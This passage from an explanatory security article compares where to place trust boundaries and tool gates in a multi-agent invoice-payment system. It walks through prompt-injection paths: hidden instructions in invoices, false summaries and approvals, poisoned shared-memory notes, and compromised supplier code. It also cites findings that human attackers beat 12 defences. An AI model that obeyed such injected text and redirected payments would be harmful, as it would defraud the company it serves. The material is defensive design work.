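A company that puts its main check at the payment tool accepts that a bad request will sometimes reach it. The SC Media article recommends starting from this assumption. It cites Nasr and colleagues, who tested 12 defences against prompt injection and found that human attackers could get past all of them. Their result is a good reason not to rely on a model to resist attack, but it doesn't measure how well tool gates work, and the gate experiments described earlier are better evidence for that.

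NIST's ten principles also support this placement. According to Biometric Update, they separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. They also call for four measures to be used together against a confused deputy: fixed, predictable access decisions, delegation, least privilege, and keeping policy separate from the agent.

The protection depends on how much of the request the agent writes. In a common design, a separate process adds the payment credential to the agent's request, so the model never sees it. But if the payer still writes the web address, a compromised payer can direct the request and its credential to the attacker's server. The SC Media article recommends sealed tool endpoints instead. The payer could then only name the payment tool and fill in fixed fields such as an order number, and a separate process would write the request and send it to the bank. The author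 found no single project that fully provided this, so the company would have to build some of it.

Someone also has to write and maintain a policy for every tool that can do harm. A gate on payments doesn't stop an agent from emailing the supplier list to an outsider, so the email tool needs its own gate. No gate can stop the finance director from believing an agent's false report.

### The four placements in the invoice system

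To compare the placements, suppose the company adopts only one of them, and the attacker wants a payment sent to the wrong account.

If the boundary is around every agent, each agent has its own key and permissions, but nothing checks the content of its messages. If the boundary is around the organisation, the company screens what comes in, and its agents then trust each other. If boundaries are placed where exposure or authority changes, code limits what the reader can send and treats its notes in the shared memory as outside data. Before the payer sees an invoice, code also confirms that the checker approved it, including the account number. The gate at the payment tool compares each account with supplier records that no agent can edit.

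| What the attacker controls | Around every agent | Around the organisation | Where exposure or authority changes | At the payment tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reader | It can't call the payment tool, but its false summary gets through | The false summary gets through | A false account number can't leave the reader | The gate refuses the wrong account |
| The approver | False approvals carry a genuine signature and get through | False approvals get through | Invoices that the checker didn't pass can't reach the payer | The gate refuses the wrong account, whoever signed |
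| The shared memory | Every agent with permission to read a false note may believe it | All four agents may believe a false note | Code keeps the reader's notes out of payments, unless the attacker can relabel them | The gate refuses the wrong account, but the note remains |
| A supplier whose code runs in all four agents | The attacker can use all four agents' keys | The company has already let the code in | The code runs on both sides of each boundary | The gate refuses the wrong account, unless it runs the same code |

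The gate does best here partly because the comparison counts only payments to the wrong account. If a real supplier billed the company for goods that never arrived, the gate would allow the payment because the account is correct. The company would need a checker or an approver with access to delivery records to catch the false bill. If the attacker wanted to copy the supplier list, the payment gate would not help. Separate permissions for each agent would help most, because they limit which agents can read the list.

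Compromising the shared supplier defeats more of the placements than any other compromise in the table, which is another reason not to use the agents' third-party packages in the gate.

### When to merge two agents

The company can sometimes remove a link between two agents instead of guarding it. Suppose one agent extracts the text from each invoice and another summarises it. Both handle the stranger's words, neither has any authority, and both run on the same model. A boundary between them would protect very little, because the second agent has to read whatever the first one extracts, including any hidden instruction. Merging them removes the need for a set of keys and a message format, and leaves one less place where information can get lost. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Cemri and colleagues in which miscoordination between agents accounted for about a third of the failures in multi-agent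 systems.

The decision is harder when the second agent is supposed to check the first. The company then has to compare the losses that the second agent prevents with those that the handoff causes. Merging is better if

p × c < d

where p is the chance that the first agent lets an attack through, c is the share of those attacks that the second agent stops, and d is the chance that the handoff causes a loss that a single agent would have avoided.

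Suppose the checker passes 5% of doctored invoices, and the approver, which sees only the checker's note, stops a tenth of those. That leaves losses on 4.5% of doctored invoices. If the handoff sometimes drops the finance director's instruction to wait for a phone call, and this causes a loss on another 1%, the two agents lose money on 5.5%, compared with 5% for a merged agent.

The formula covers attacks that fool an agent, but not attacks that take one over. A merged agent would hold the signing key and have access to the company's records, so an attacker who controlled it could approve false invoices without compromising anything else. It may be better to give the approver its own access to the supplier records. If the approver then stops 80% of the doctored invoices that the checker misses, it prevents a loss on 4% of all doctored invoices, which easily outweighs the 1% lost to the handoff.

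Merging the reading agent with the paying agent would be a bad idea even if handoffs between them often failed, because one agent would then read strangers' text, hold the payment credential and move money.

The payer may not need to be an agent, because it has no decision left to make once the gate has determined the account and the amount. Reid and colleagues advise against using an autonomous agent when a simpler workflow can do the job. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners go further, recommending agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out moving money. The company could replace the payer with a short program that only sends each approved order number to the gate, and no wording in an invoice could change what that program does.
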